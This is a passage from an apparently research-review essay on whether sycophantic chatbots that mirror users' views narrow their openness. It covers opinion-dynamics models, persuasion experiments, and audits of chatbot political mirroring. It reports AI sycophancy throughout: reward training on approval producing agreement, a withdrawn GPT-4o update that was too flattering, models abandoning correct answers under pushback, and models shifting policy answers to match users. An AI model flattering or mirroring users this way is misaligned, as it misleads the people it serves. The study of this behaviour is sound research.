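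p(h | d) = p(d | h) · p(h) / p(d)

Here p(d) is how likely she thought the example was, averaged over all her hypotheses. Because she picked h\* in proportion to the same probabilities, p(d) is also the actual chance that the chatbot shows her d. Her average belief in h after the chat is therefore the sum of p(h | d) times p(d) over every possible d. This p(d) cancels the one in the denominator of p(h | d), and the sum is p(h), her belief before the chat, so on average the chat does not change her belief.

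An individual user's belief still changes a great deal. Over many rounds, the examples look as if one of Ruth's hypotheses had been picked at random, in proportion to her initial belief in it, and were true. She gradually becomes certain of that hypothesis. If 100 users each start out 70% sure of one hypothesis and 30% sure of the other, about 70 end up certain of the first and about 30 of the second, regardless of which is correct.

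Batista and Griffiths's model is hard to test by comparing group averages, because under it the average belief of people who began at 70% would stay at 70%. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* cites both Bayesian papers for the worry that users will follow a chatbot "down a rabbit hole", and checks whether people who leaned in opposite directions end up further apart on average. If people's choices are proportional to their beliefs, finding no change in the averages wouldn't count against Batista and Griffiths's model. It would count against the made-up-facts version of Chandra and colleagues' model, in which a user who leans one way is, on average, pushed further that way.

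Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a variant of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In this kind of puzzle, most people first guess a narrower rule, such as "each number goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a hypothesis, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. After the first round, the sequences came from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The researchers had set it up in one of five ways, and the table covers four of them.

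| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it liked (default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot had nearly the same effect as one instructed to confirm whatever the participant thought. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot, while people who saw only sequences that fit their hypothesis became slightly more confident in a rule that was usually wrong. Sequences that broke the hypothesis led to more discoveries than fitting ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the random group, 16% of people dropped out before their final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group with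 fitting sequences, though this could hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points.

The fifth chatbot was instructed to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, with no guidance on sequences. Of its users, 11.8% found the rule, twice the share for the default chatbot. The choice of examples may therefore do more harm than flattery, but with about 100 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

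The large drop in confidence in the random group is encouraging for the question about enclaves, because these people responded strongly once they saw examples that didn't fit. Users of the default chatbot may have been just as willing to change their minds but had less reason to. A fourth round could have tested this by giving everyone the same sequence that didn't fit and checking whether people who had just seen two rounds of agreement reacted to it less. The puzzle also took about five minutes, and nobody had cared about the answer beforehand, so it is a poor guide to how Ruth would respond to arguments about rent.

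### When certainty narrows the bound

Both Bayesian models predict that agreement makes users more certain. If more certain people also respond to a narrower range of opinions, that would be enough to connect these models to bounded confidence. Martins (2008), in *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models*, identified an assumption under which certainty does narrow the range of opinions people respond to.

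Suppose Ben's opinion is x, with an uncertainty σ, and Tom tells him x′. If Ben assumed that Tom was as well informed as he is, he would move halfway toward him, however far apart they were. There would be no bound. Martins therefore adds a doubt. Ben thinks there is a probability p that Tom knows something about the subject, and otherwise Tom's opinion is just noise. A surprising opinion is more likely to be noise, so after hearing it Ben revises that probability to

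p\* = p · N / (p · N + 1 − p), where N = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

He then moves by p\* times half the distance. When Tom's opinion is many σ away, N is tiny, p\* is close to zero, and Ben barely moves. So σ works like the confidence bound, except that influence never reaches exactly zero. In simulations with 10,000 people whose uncertainty stayed fixed, a σ of 0.02 left seven separate opinions, while 0.1 led to consensus.

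Martins then let people's uncertainty change as well:

σ²(t+1) = σ²(t) · (1 − p\*/2) + p\*(1 − p\*) · ((x − x′)/2)²

For a mirror, x′ equals x and the last term disappears. Ben finds an opinion identical to his own very credible, so p\* is close to 1 and each chat nearly halves σ². Suppose he starts with σ = 0.1 and p = 0.7, and Tom's opinion is 0.20 away from his. Tom would move Ben's opinion by 0.056 before any chat with the mirror, by 0.025 after one chat, and by only 0.002 after two. Ben has grown so sure of his opinion that he takes Tom's disagreement as a sign that Tom doesn't know what he is talking about.

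This is the clearest way an agreeable chatbot could close someone's mind, but it depends on two assumptions. Ben has to count each echo as a new opinion from someone as well informed as he is. If he realized that the chatbot was only repeating him, he would learn nothing from its agreement and σ wouldn't change. He also has to treat disagreement as evidence that the other person is uninformed. Someone who thinks "Tom sees this very differently, so I may have missed something" could become surer over time and still respond to distant views. Martins's simulated people also grew stubborn without a chatbot, just from talking to one another. In one run, their average uncertainty fell from 0.1 to less than 0.00002, much faster than we would expect of real people.

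A model can also assume the opposite, that agreement makes people more open. Li, Luo and Porter (2023), in *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds*, assumed that people become more receptive to those they have compromised with. They gave each pair of people its own bound, c. When two people meet, their bound rises to c + γ(1 − c) if their opinions are within c of each other and falls to δ · c if they are further apart, where γ and δ are between 0 and 1. In simulations on various networks, this usually led to fewer large groups than a fixed bound did.

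A mirroring chatbot always falls within the user's bound. With γ = 0.1, Ruth's bound toward it would grow from 0.25 to 0.56 in five chats, while her bound toward Tom would stay the same. She would then be open to the chatbot even when it disagreed with her. A chatbot that had agreed with her for months might be able to persuade her of Tom's view when Tom himself couldn't, or of a much more harmful view. Li and colleagues based their rule on research about trust and did not estimate it from data, so it doesn't refute Martins. But it shows that the predicted effect of a mirroring chatbot depends heavily on whether openness is a trait of a person or of a relationship.

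Certainty can also trap a belief in place when there is no bound of any kind. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe a belief by its log-odds, H = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when the user is undecided and grows without limit as she becomes certain. When neither side has a natural advantage, H changes at the rate

dH/dt = a · H − 2r · sinh(H)

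The first term is the chatbot's influence. Its strength, a, is the degree to which the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys flattery, so a is zero for a user who doesn't enjoy flattery at all. The second term pulls the user back toward indecision, with strength r. The function sinh(H) is close to H when H is small and grows much faster when H is large.

If a is less than 2r, the user drifts back to indecision whatever the chatbot does. Above that threshold, even the slightest leaning grows until it levels off. With r = 0.5, the user ends up about 83% sure of one view or the other at a = 1.5, and about 90% sure at a = 2. A steady stream of outside evidence can change her mind if it is strong enough, but it has to be nearly three times as strong at a = 2 as at a = 1.5. Weaker evidence shifts her belief a little, but only until the evidence stops.

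This comes close to a belief enclave, but the distance between their views plays no part. Tom could persuade her with a strong enough case however far apart they were. The result also depends on directional updating, in which hearing her own view moves her further in the same direction. Neither a nor r comes from measurements of real users. *Teacher Knows It Best*, by the same three researchers, also describes a model by Paul Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as its user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral.

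The models disagree about what repeated agreement does mainly because they make different assumptions about how people interpret it:

| Model | Effect of an echo on the user | Assumption that does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pairwise model | None | People move only toward opinions that differ from their own |
| Chandra and colleagues | Higher certainty | The user takes selected evidence for a fair sample |
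| Batista and Griffiths | Higher certainty | The user takes examples made to fit her view for examples from the world |
| Variance rule of Weisbuch and colleagues | Narrower bound | People judge their own uncertainty by the spread of opinions they hear |
| Martins | Higher certainty and a narrower bound | Echoes are independent evidence, and distant opinions suggest ignorance |
| Li and colleagues | Wider bound, toward the chatbot only | Openness belongs to a relationship and grows with agreement |
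| Ghosh and colleagues | A belief that only strong evidence can reverse | An echo pushes the user further in the direction she already leans |

### One chatbot for everyone

Models of whole populations mostly leave out the mirroring of each user's views. They treat the chatbot as a single source that everyone shares, which usually brings people's opinions closer together. An early example, *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (2023), found, as earlier opinion models had, that people who accept a wider range of opinions reach consensus.

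*Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (Rodrigo, 2025) added an "Oracle" that reports the average opinion of the whole community. In simulations of 500 people, everyone reached consensus if they all gave the Oracle some weight, even just 1%. For example, the five neighbors with a bound of 0.25 had settled at 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85, and the Oracle would report their average, 0.5. If each of them moves 1% of the way toward it every round, the outer groups are within 0.25 of the middle neighbor after 34 rounds, and all five can merge.

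When people instead listened to the Oracle only if its opinion was within their bound, separate groups usually survived, as they did without an Oracle, although some populations still reached consensus. A shared chatbot can therefore reunite a divided population only if people listen to it when they disagree with it. Mirroring might make them more willing to do so, if agreement builds the kind of trust that Li and colleagues assume, but a chatbot that mirrors everyone gives them no common opinion to converge on. If each of the five neighbors had a personal mirroring chatbot instead of the Oracle, the three groups would stay where they were.

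Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, are less optimistic about shared chatbots, but for a different reason. In their model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each starts with one noisy piece of information and then repeatedly averages the beliefs of the people they listen to. An AI system trains on everyone's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If m(t) is the weighted average of beliefs in its training data, its output a(t) follows

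a(t+1) = ρ · a(t) + (1 − ρ) · m(t)

A low ρ means that the system updates quickly. Each person gives the output a weight β and the people around them the rest.

As in the early averaging models, nobody has a confidence bound, so all beliefs converge and no enclave can form, but people can still agree on the wrong answer. Acemoglu and colleagues study a majority and a minority who listen mainly to their own group, which gives the majority too much influence over the outcome. If the AI system updates quickly, it learns beliefs that the majority has already shaped and feeds them back to everybody. Essentially no weighting of the two groups in the training data improves the final answer across the whole range of situations they consider unless ρ is above a certain value.

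Acemoglu and colleagues also modeled local aggregators, each of which trains on the group with first-hand knowledge of a topic. These brought the final consensus closer to the truth on every topic than having no aggregator did. Replacing them with one global system made the consensus less accurate on at least one topic. This result doesn't support personal chatbots, because a local aggregator combines what many people know, while a chatbot that mirrors its user repeats one person's views back to her.

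In this kind of averaging, people who rely heavily on a chatbot that mirrors them would pull everyone else toward their own views rather than end up in enclaves. Suppose Ruth and Tom each give equal weight to their own opinion and the other's, and they agree on 0.60. If Ruth gives half of her weight to a chatbot that mirrors her, she changes her mind more slowly while Tom changes his as quickly as before, and they agree on 0.63. If she gives it nine-tenths, her opinion counts ten times as much as Tom's, and they agree on 0.68. In general, giving a mirror a weight of β multiplies a person's influence on the final consensus, relative to everyone else's, by 1/(1 − β).

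Only *Teacher Knows It Best* combines sycophantic chatbots with a social network. As in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, each simulated person has a chatbot that amplifies their beliefs, but here people also conform to their neighbors. Without intervention, the network stays stuck in a false belief. *Teacher Knows It Best* then turns a few of the best-connected people into "teachers", who start out mistaken, learn the truth, and move toward it at a steady speed without conforming to anyone. A small number of teachers could bring the whole network out of the false belief. The formula for when this happens works less well in networks made up of tightly knit circles, where one would expect enclaves.

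The researchers also asked how best to use a limited budget, which they define as the teachers' share of all connections multiplied by their speed. A few fast teachers are more effective than many slow ones if the teachers' own starting belief is far enough on the false side. But in this model, a teacher's pull on her neighbors grows with the distance between their beliefs, so a teacher who has moved far ahead pulls the hardest. Under bounded confidence, she would soon be out of range and have no influence on them, so many slow teachers could be more effective.

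## Tests of whether people ignore distant opinions

A chatbot can narrow Ruth's confidence bound only if she has one. Modelers assume bounds largely because bounds keep simulated populations from agreeing, which isn't evidence that people have them. The psychology behind the assumption predates the models and comes from social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in *Social Judgment* (1961). They proposed that people compare a message with their own position and respond according to how far away it seems.

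### Measuring what a person accepts

In a common version of the theory's procedure, a person reads roughly nine statements that run from one extreme to the other. For rents, the first might be that the city should never limit them, and the last that it should strictly cap the rent on every home. The person marks the statement they agree with most and any others they find acceptable, which together make up their latitude of acceptance. They then mark the statement they object to most and any others they object to, which make up their latitude of rejection. The unmarked statements are their latitude of noncommitment.

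An experimenter could ask a user in January, and again in June, which statements on an issue she accepts and which one is her favorite. If she accepted five statements the first time and three the second, her latitude of acceptance would have narrowed, even if her favorite was the same. The procedure can therefore measure openness separately from position, and also asking how sure she is would measure certainty separately from both.

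This measure records which statements Ruth says she accepts, but the confidence bound concerns which opinions can change hers. She might have rejected the statement that new buildings should be exempt from rent caps in December, and still have been persuaded of it by Tom in January. The latitudes can also change for reasons other than closed-mindedness. According to social judgment theory, people who care more about an issue reject more statements about it, so a chatbot that made rents matter more to Ruth could widen her latitude of rejection without agreeing with her.

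The more direct test is to measure people's influence-response function, which could have several shapes:

- **Rising:** people move further toward an opinion the further away it is.
- **Humped:** the shift grows at first, then shrinks at larger distances.
- **Cut off:** the shift grows up to the confidence bound and is zero beyond it.
- **Repelling:** beyond some distance, people move away from the opinion.

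The standard bounded-confidence models need influence to stop once two opinions are too far apart. Social judgment theory also allows for distant opinions to push people further away, as in the model by Jager and Amblard.

### Showing people a stranger's opinion

Takács, Flache and Mäs tested these shapes with as few other influences as possible in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016). In their first experiment, sociology students at the University of Groningen rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw how one other person had rated one of the issues, with no arguments and no information about that person, and rated the issue again. The analysis covers 617 such exchanges among 89 students.

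Students moved about a third of a point further toward the other person for each extra point of distance between their opinions, with no sign of the effect weakening when the two strongly disagreed. Students who already agreed with the other person moved about 4 points away on average. Because they started at the same number as the other person, any change in their answer, whatever the reason, counted as moving away.

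Random variation in the ratings could also exaggerate the shifts at large distances. If Ruth's first rating is unusually high by chance, she looks further from most people than she really is, and her second rating will probably be lower regardless of whose opinion she sees. A comparison group that rated the issues twice without seeing anyone's opinion would show how much of the slope this explains.

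In the second experiment, 100 students exchanged opinions with a real but anonymous partner in the same room. In 470 of the 850 exchanges, the researchers tried to make the partner less likable, for example by revealing that he or she had betrayed the student in a cooperation game or sent them an insulting message. After seeing the partner's opinion, 33% of these students moved toward it, 9% moved away and 58% didn't change. The figures were nearly the same when the researchers didn't try to make the partner less likable (35%, 7% and 58%). Once the partners had also sent each other persuasive messages, about 54% had moved closer in both conditions.

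Making partners less likable hardly mattered, but this was a weak test of how people respond to someone they strongly dislike. The attempt to make partners unlikable lowered the students' average rating of them only from 60 to 57 on a 100-point scale, which is still positive.

### Facebook users and filter bubbles

Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, used arguments instead of bare numbers. They recruited 199 Dutch Facebook users with an interest in politics, since such people were more likely to disagree strongly with something. Participants read posts of 100 to 200 words for or against development aid and tax deals with multinationals. They rated their own opinion before and after, and also where they thought the author stood. The researchers then fitted the formula

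shift = α · d · (1 − γ · d)

Here d is the distance between the two opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, α is how persuasive the post is, and γ is how quickly influence weakens with distance. If γ is zero, the shift increases in a straight line with distance. If γ is above 1, the shift falls to zero at a distance of 1/γ, and people whose opinions are further than that from the post move away from it.

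The estimates were about 0.21 for α and 1.24 for γ. The resulting curve peaks at a distance of 0.40, where people move about 0.04 towards the post, and crosses zero at 0.81, so only people more than four fifths of the scale away from a post would move away from it. Keijzer and colleagues took this as support for influence that weakens with distance, and as weak evidence of repulsion. Even the first conclusion is weakly supported, because a formula in which influence does not weaken with distance fitted the data about equally well.

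A week later, 62 of the participants rated the issues again. If anything, their opinions had moved further toward the posts, and the researchers cannot explain why. The curve crossed zero at a similar distance, 0.73.

The wording of a post also greatly changed the responses. Some posts appealed to fairness and the avoidance of harm, which tend to persuade people on the left, and others to loyalty, authority and purity, which tend to persuade people on the right. According to the fitted curves, the most right-wing participants moved away from posts about fairness and harm even when they already nearly agreed with the conclusion. The effect of wording had mostly disappeared a week later. It still makes the effect of distance harder to judge, since people who are far apart on rents often also use different moral terms. If the landlord can't persuade Ruth, the reason may be his talk of property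 owners' rights rather than the distance of 0.60 between them.

In a second study, 272 people read posts that earlier participants had written. Their opinions changed no more than those of people who only answered the same question twice. The same study tested whether readers respond less to authors whose politics seem different from their own. According to the abstract, they do, but the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero.

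Keijzer and colleagues then asked what their curve would mean for filter bubbles. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had argued in 2017 that showing people articles from the opposite side can deepen polarization. That could happen if distant opinions repel people strongly enough. When the researchers simulated 50 easily repelled people and let each hear from most of the others, the group split into two camps at opposite ends of the opinion scale.

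The simulation gave a different result when it used the curve from the first Facebook study. Each simulated person heard only from a set number of people with the most similar opinions. Across 10,000 runs, everyone's opinions ended up closer together when that number was larger. Repulsion was too rare to matter. The simulation made agreement easy because opinions started evenly spread and everyone was equally likely to speak. In practice, people with extreme views tend to speak up more. The simulation also relied on posts written by the researchers, whereas posts by ordinary users had no detectable effect.

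### Factual questions and matters of taste

Distance had a clearer effect when the question had a right answer. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*, asked 59 people 15 general-knowledge questions. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 6, saw another participant's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured the distance between the two answers as a share of the person's first answer. For example, if someone first guessed that a river was 2,000 miles long, another participant's answer of 3,000 miles would be 50% away.

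- If the other guess is within 30% of hers, say 2,400 miles, she will probably keep her answer and may become surer of it.
- Between 30% and 110% away, or roughly 2,600 to 4,200 miles, the other guess has its strongest influence. She will probably compromise if the other person is at least as confident as she is.
- Further away than that, the influence weakens but doesn't disappear. Most people still compromised with someone who was markedly more confident.

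A distant answer could also make people less confident even when they kept their own answer. Participants who started out very confident had an almost 70% chance of losing some confidence after seeing one, which wouldn't happen if they ignored distant opinions.

A chatbot that mirrors its user would give only replies in the nearest zone, where people kept their answers and grew surer. In the experiment, though, the matching answer came from another person who had reached it independently, while a mirroring chatbot repeats the user's own view. It is also unclear how well the zones apply to politics. When two guesses about a river are far apart, at least one is badly wrong. But Ruth may understand why a landlord disagrees with her about rents and not think either of them has made a mistake.

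Not all similar experiments have found that the distance between opinions matters. Starnini and colleagues describe one by Chacoma and Zanette in which people kept their own answer, adopted the other person's or compromised, depending on the difference in confidence. The distance between the answers had a negligible effect. Starnini and colleagues also cite an experiment by Balietti and colleagues on wealth redistribution as support for bounded confidence, because people's opinions converged more when they felt close to the other person. But feeling close to someone is different from having a similar opinion, since people can feel close to a relative they disagree with.

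This is difficult to test partly because an experimenter can't easily set a participant's bound. Adams, White and Araujo (2022) make this point in *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* and instead test Martins's model, in which people discount a distant opinion because they suspect its holder is uninformed. An experimenter can control the chance that the other person is informed. They built an online game about finding a hidden dot, which 257 people played 3,760 times. Players first saw a blue circle, which was a reliable clue, and then a red one, which stood for someone else's opinion. A traffic light showed whether the red circle had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of being reliable. Players then drew their own circle.

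The model predicted players' circles reasonably well when the two clues were close together, but when they were far apart, players' responses looked more like a choice between the two than a compromise. If opinions work the same way, a person who encounters a distant view would usually keep her own and occasionally adopt the new one completely. An average over many people would then show a moderate shift that hardly any of them had made. However, players had no attachment to a blue circle they had first seen seconds earlier, so their responses may not reflect how people treat opinions they care about.

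Tang, Snijders and Flache (2025), in *An Empirical and Simulation Investigation of Bounded Confidence and Negative Influence*, studied everyday life using repeated surveys of adolescents' social networks and of how much they liked rap and hip-hop clothing. Their statistical model had one term for ignoring distant opinions and another for moving away from them, and only the second was statistically significant. A simulation based on the estimates still produced little polarization.

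This counts somewhat against bounded confidence, although a term may not be significant just because its effect is hard to detect. The finding about moving away may not extend far beyond clothes. Teenagers often dress to avoid looking like certain other teenagers, but people probably choose their views on rent control that way less often.

### Opinion ranges in online networks

Records from social media cover far more people than any of these experiments. In *Change my Mind*, Pansanella, Morini and colleagues (2022) collected 20 months of posts and comments by more than a million users of r/politics, a large Reddit forum. They used a text classifier to score each user's politics every month from 0 (anti-Trump) to 1 (pro-Trump), then estimated each user's confidence bound. Most bounds were below 0.2, which would make most of these users closed-minded.

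However, their method assumes that users have bounds, so it couldn't have shown that they don't. Suppose Ruth scores 0.70 one month and talks to people at 0.66, 0.50 and 0.10. The method averages her score with the nearest person's, then averages the result with the next nearest person's, and so on, which gives predictions of 0.68, 0.59 and about 0.35 for her next score. If she then scores 0.60, the second prediction is closest, so the method sets her bound at 0.20, the distance from 0.70 to 0.50. It would do the same if nobody had influenced her and she had just posted about different news stories. The classifier was also wrong about 17% of the time on the posts used to test it, so some of the changes it recorded were probably errors.

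In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) used part of the same data to measure the range of opinions, from lowest to highest, among the people each user replied to or followed. The median range was 0.33 on r/politics in May 2018, 0.19 among Italian Twitter users discussing Covid vaccines, and between 0.29 and 0.56 in six Twitter networks on subjects such as abortion and gun control. In all three datasets, the ranges were narrower than they would have been if people had picked their contacts at random.

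These ranges describe whom people are in contact with, not whether someone with more distant opinions would influence them. People may be open to views that they don't encounter because of their feed or their choice of company, as the five neighbors with the filtered feed were. Similarity can even result from openness, since people who persuade one another end up with similar opinions.

A range of 0.33 also differs from a confidence bound of 0.33, because the range needn't be centered on the user's own opinion. In the vaccine network, fewer than half of the users had an opinion between the lowest and highest opinions of the people they replied to. Some of the replies were probably attacks.

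Luan and colleagues make no claim about how opinions change. They acknowledge that algorithms or a shortage of opposing views could partly explain the pattern. They add that the earlier analysis of the Reddit data gave "only limited support" to bounded confidence as a description of how people update their opinions.

### Chatbots that argue against the user

Most people in the experiments so far saw only a number or a short post. A chatbot can argue at length and answer objections, so experiments with chatbots can better test whether a well-argued but distant opinion can shift someone's view.

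Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, typically from 80 to around 64 on a 100-point scale for someone who started at 80. The effect was still present two months later, and it also appeared among people who held the belief firmly and considered it important to who they were. The chatbot's position was near the opposite end of the scale, so people in the standard models would have ignored it under any bound small enough to split a population.

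Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, extended this to ordinary politics, with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 issues. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points out of 100 on average, and by about 26 points if they initially disagreed with the chatbot. People who disagree have more room to move, which probably explains some of the difference, but if people ignored distant opinions, those who disagreed would have moved less. Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the setups that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

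People's views shifted much less on whom to vote for in a US presidential election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. American voters had already heard a lot about both candidates, so the smaller effect may be due more to how settled their views were than to how far those views were from the chatbot's.

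These experiments show that distant opinions can move people, but they don't show how influence changes with distance. Each chatbot argued for a fixed side, so distance varied only with participants' starting opinions, and people who start far away may differ in other ways. The researchers also told the chatbots to persuade, which is nearly the opposite of what a mirroring chatbot does.

Being open to a chatbot also does not make a person open to other people. Ruth might accept an argument against rent caps from a chatbot but dismiss it as self-interested if it came from her brother-in-law, who owns flats. The model by Li and colleagues allows for this because it gives each pair of people its own bound.

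### Which curve fits best

The fitted curves from the two sets of experiments with opinions at known distances give predictions for Ruth, who is 0.20 away from Tom and 0.60 away from the landlord:

| Experiment | Shift toward Tom | Shift toward the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Takács and colleagues, stranger's rating | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Takács and colleagues, live partner's rating, no attempt to create dislike | 0.05 | 0.08 |
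| Keijzer and colleagues, right after reading a post | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Keijzer and colleagues, a week after reading a post | 0.07 | 0.05 |

With a bound of 0.25, every number in the last column would be zero. On average, people don't seem to ignore distant opinions. The evidence favors a curve that rises over short distances and then keeps rising, levels off or declines. If it reaches zero, it does so only when the disagreement is very large. There may be some repulsion at the far end, but the experimental results conflict.

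Averages can hide individual bounds, though. Suppose every Facebook user had a hard bound, with the bounds spread evenly between 0 and 0.81, and moved 21% of the way toward any opinion inside it. At a distance d, the share of people who still responded would be 1 − d/0.81, so the average shift would be

0.21 · d · (1 − d/0.81)

This is the same humped curve that Keijzer and colleagues estimated, up to the point where it crosses zero. We therefore can't use their data to distinguish a population in which everyone's response fades gradually from one in which each person has a sharp cut-off somewhere. Sharp cut-offs are much harder to reconcile with the rising curve in the first experiment by Takács and colleagues, because the average response would drop below that curve as more people stopped responding. To find out which pattern one person follows, researchers would have to show her many opinions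 on the same issue at different distances from her own, but the Facebook users read only one post on each issue.

If people rarely have a hard bound, something else must explain why the landlord failed to persuade Ruth. She may not trust him, or she may have heard his view too often, having listened to her brother-in-law for years. In experiments by Takács and colleagues, a second exposure to the same person's view moved people less than the first.

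So if using agreeable chatbots makes people less open, researchers would probably see smaller opinion shifts at every distance, or a curve that starts to decline sooner, rather than a boundary that moves inward. Testing Ruth only with opinions as distant as the landlord's could miss this, so the test should include nearer ones like Tom's.

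## Audits of how far chatbots adapt to a user's views

The hypothesis first assumes that chatbots mirror their users' views. Most audits find some mirroring, but the amount depends on the chatbot, the topic and which part of the answer the auditor scores.

### How training on approval produces agreement

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, describes how developers turn it into an assistant. They first train it on questions paired with good answers. Then they have it write typically four to nine answers to each of many prompts, and people rank these from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot until the reward model gives its answers high scores.

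If the people who rank a chatbot's answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference and the chatbot learns to agree. This can happen even if the raters aren't vain, because an answer that matches their beliefs can look more accurate to them.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters compare two answers that are equally good, except that one agrees with the user, and 55% of them pick that one. In the usual kind of reward model, the gap between the two scores is then ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Training that runs to its optimum changes the odds of the agreeing answer as follows:

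odds after = odds before × exp(gap / λ)

The parameter λ sets how heavily the training penalizes the chatbot for departing from its earlier behavior. If the chatbot gave both answers equally often before this training, it gives the agreeing one 88% of the time afterward at λ = 0.1 and 98% at λ = 0.05. These numbers are made up, and in practice raters also reward accuracy, which often favors the other answer. But a chatbot can end up agreeing with people much more consistently than the raters favored agreement.

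In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that the chatbots they tested often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. In the human ratings they analyzed, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people would prefer.

The best-known case came two years later, in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while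 some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update despite the testers' concerns.

Thumbs-up ratings measure approval. It is much less clear whether any company also trains its chatbots on time spent or return visits. *AI Pandering* (2026) calls chatbots "engagement-optimized" in its abstract, but it audits only their answers, which can't show what the training rewarded. Timoneda points out that developers disclose only part of the process and add further layers after training, such as hidden instructions on how to handle political questions. An outsider who sees a chatbot agree with a user usually can't tell which step caused it.

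### Four ways to score the same answer

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that she supports rent caps and asks whether they slow down building. It replies that it understands why high rents worry her, and it describes caps as protection for tenants rather than as a limit on owners. It also reports that several studies found less building under caps, and it declines to say whether her city should have one.

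An auditor who scored the tone of this answer would record strong agreement with Ruth, and one who scored the framing would record mirroring. A third who scored factual claims would find that the chatbot contradicted her, and a fourth who scored policy views would find that it took no position. All four would be right, but their results would have different implications for Ruth, since an answer with a warm tone and unwelcome facts still tells her something she could have heard from Tom.

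### Policy positions

Timoneda ran the most recent large audit in July 2026, with 7,500 conversations. In each one, a scripted user chatted with one of six systems and revealed a view on a topic over seven messages. The user then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a straight answer. Two language models scored the answers on a scale, which for abortion ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). If an answer set out both sides without choosing one, they recorded it as taking no position. The table shows how average scores varied across five kinds of user, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

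| System | Answers with no position | Average score, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate for all users |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 mirrored users the most in practice because it nearly always answered. DeepSeek's answers varied far more with the user, but it answered only about a quarter of the time. Claude mainly varied in which users it answered, taking a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and 3% of its replies to everyone else.

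Even when DeepSeek and Mistral declined to answer the direct question, their replies to the user's earlier statements had leaned further toward the user's views with each message. By the fourth statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. An audit that began with the direct question would have missed this shift. Grok moved away from the views of strongly liberal users, arguing for restrictions on abortion.

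All six systems mirrored users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back from mirroring them on abortion were able to adapt. On climate change, the average answers of four systems differed by less than 0.2 points between strong skeptics and people who strongly accepted the science. Gemma avoided answering skeptics about half the time. Grok sided outright with skeptics in roughly a quarter of its answers to them, although its answers to users who had revealed nothing about themselves were close to the scientific consensus. Every system condemned Nazism as firmly to a user who sympathized with it as to a neutral one.

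The dispute over rent control is partly about values, as with abortion, so a chatbot can adapt more to a user's views on rent control than on climate change without saying anything false.

Much larger shifts appear when the user states a party and the chatbot has to choose from a list. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the models had no information about the user, each gave answers closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14% and 43%. It rose to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

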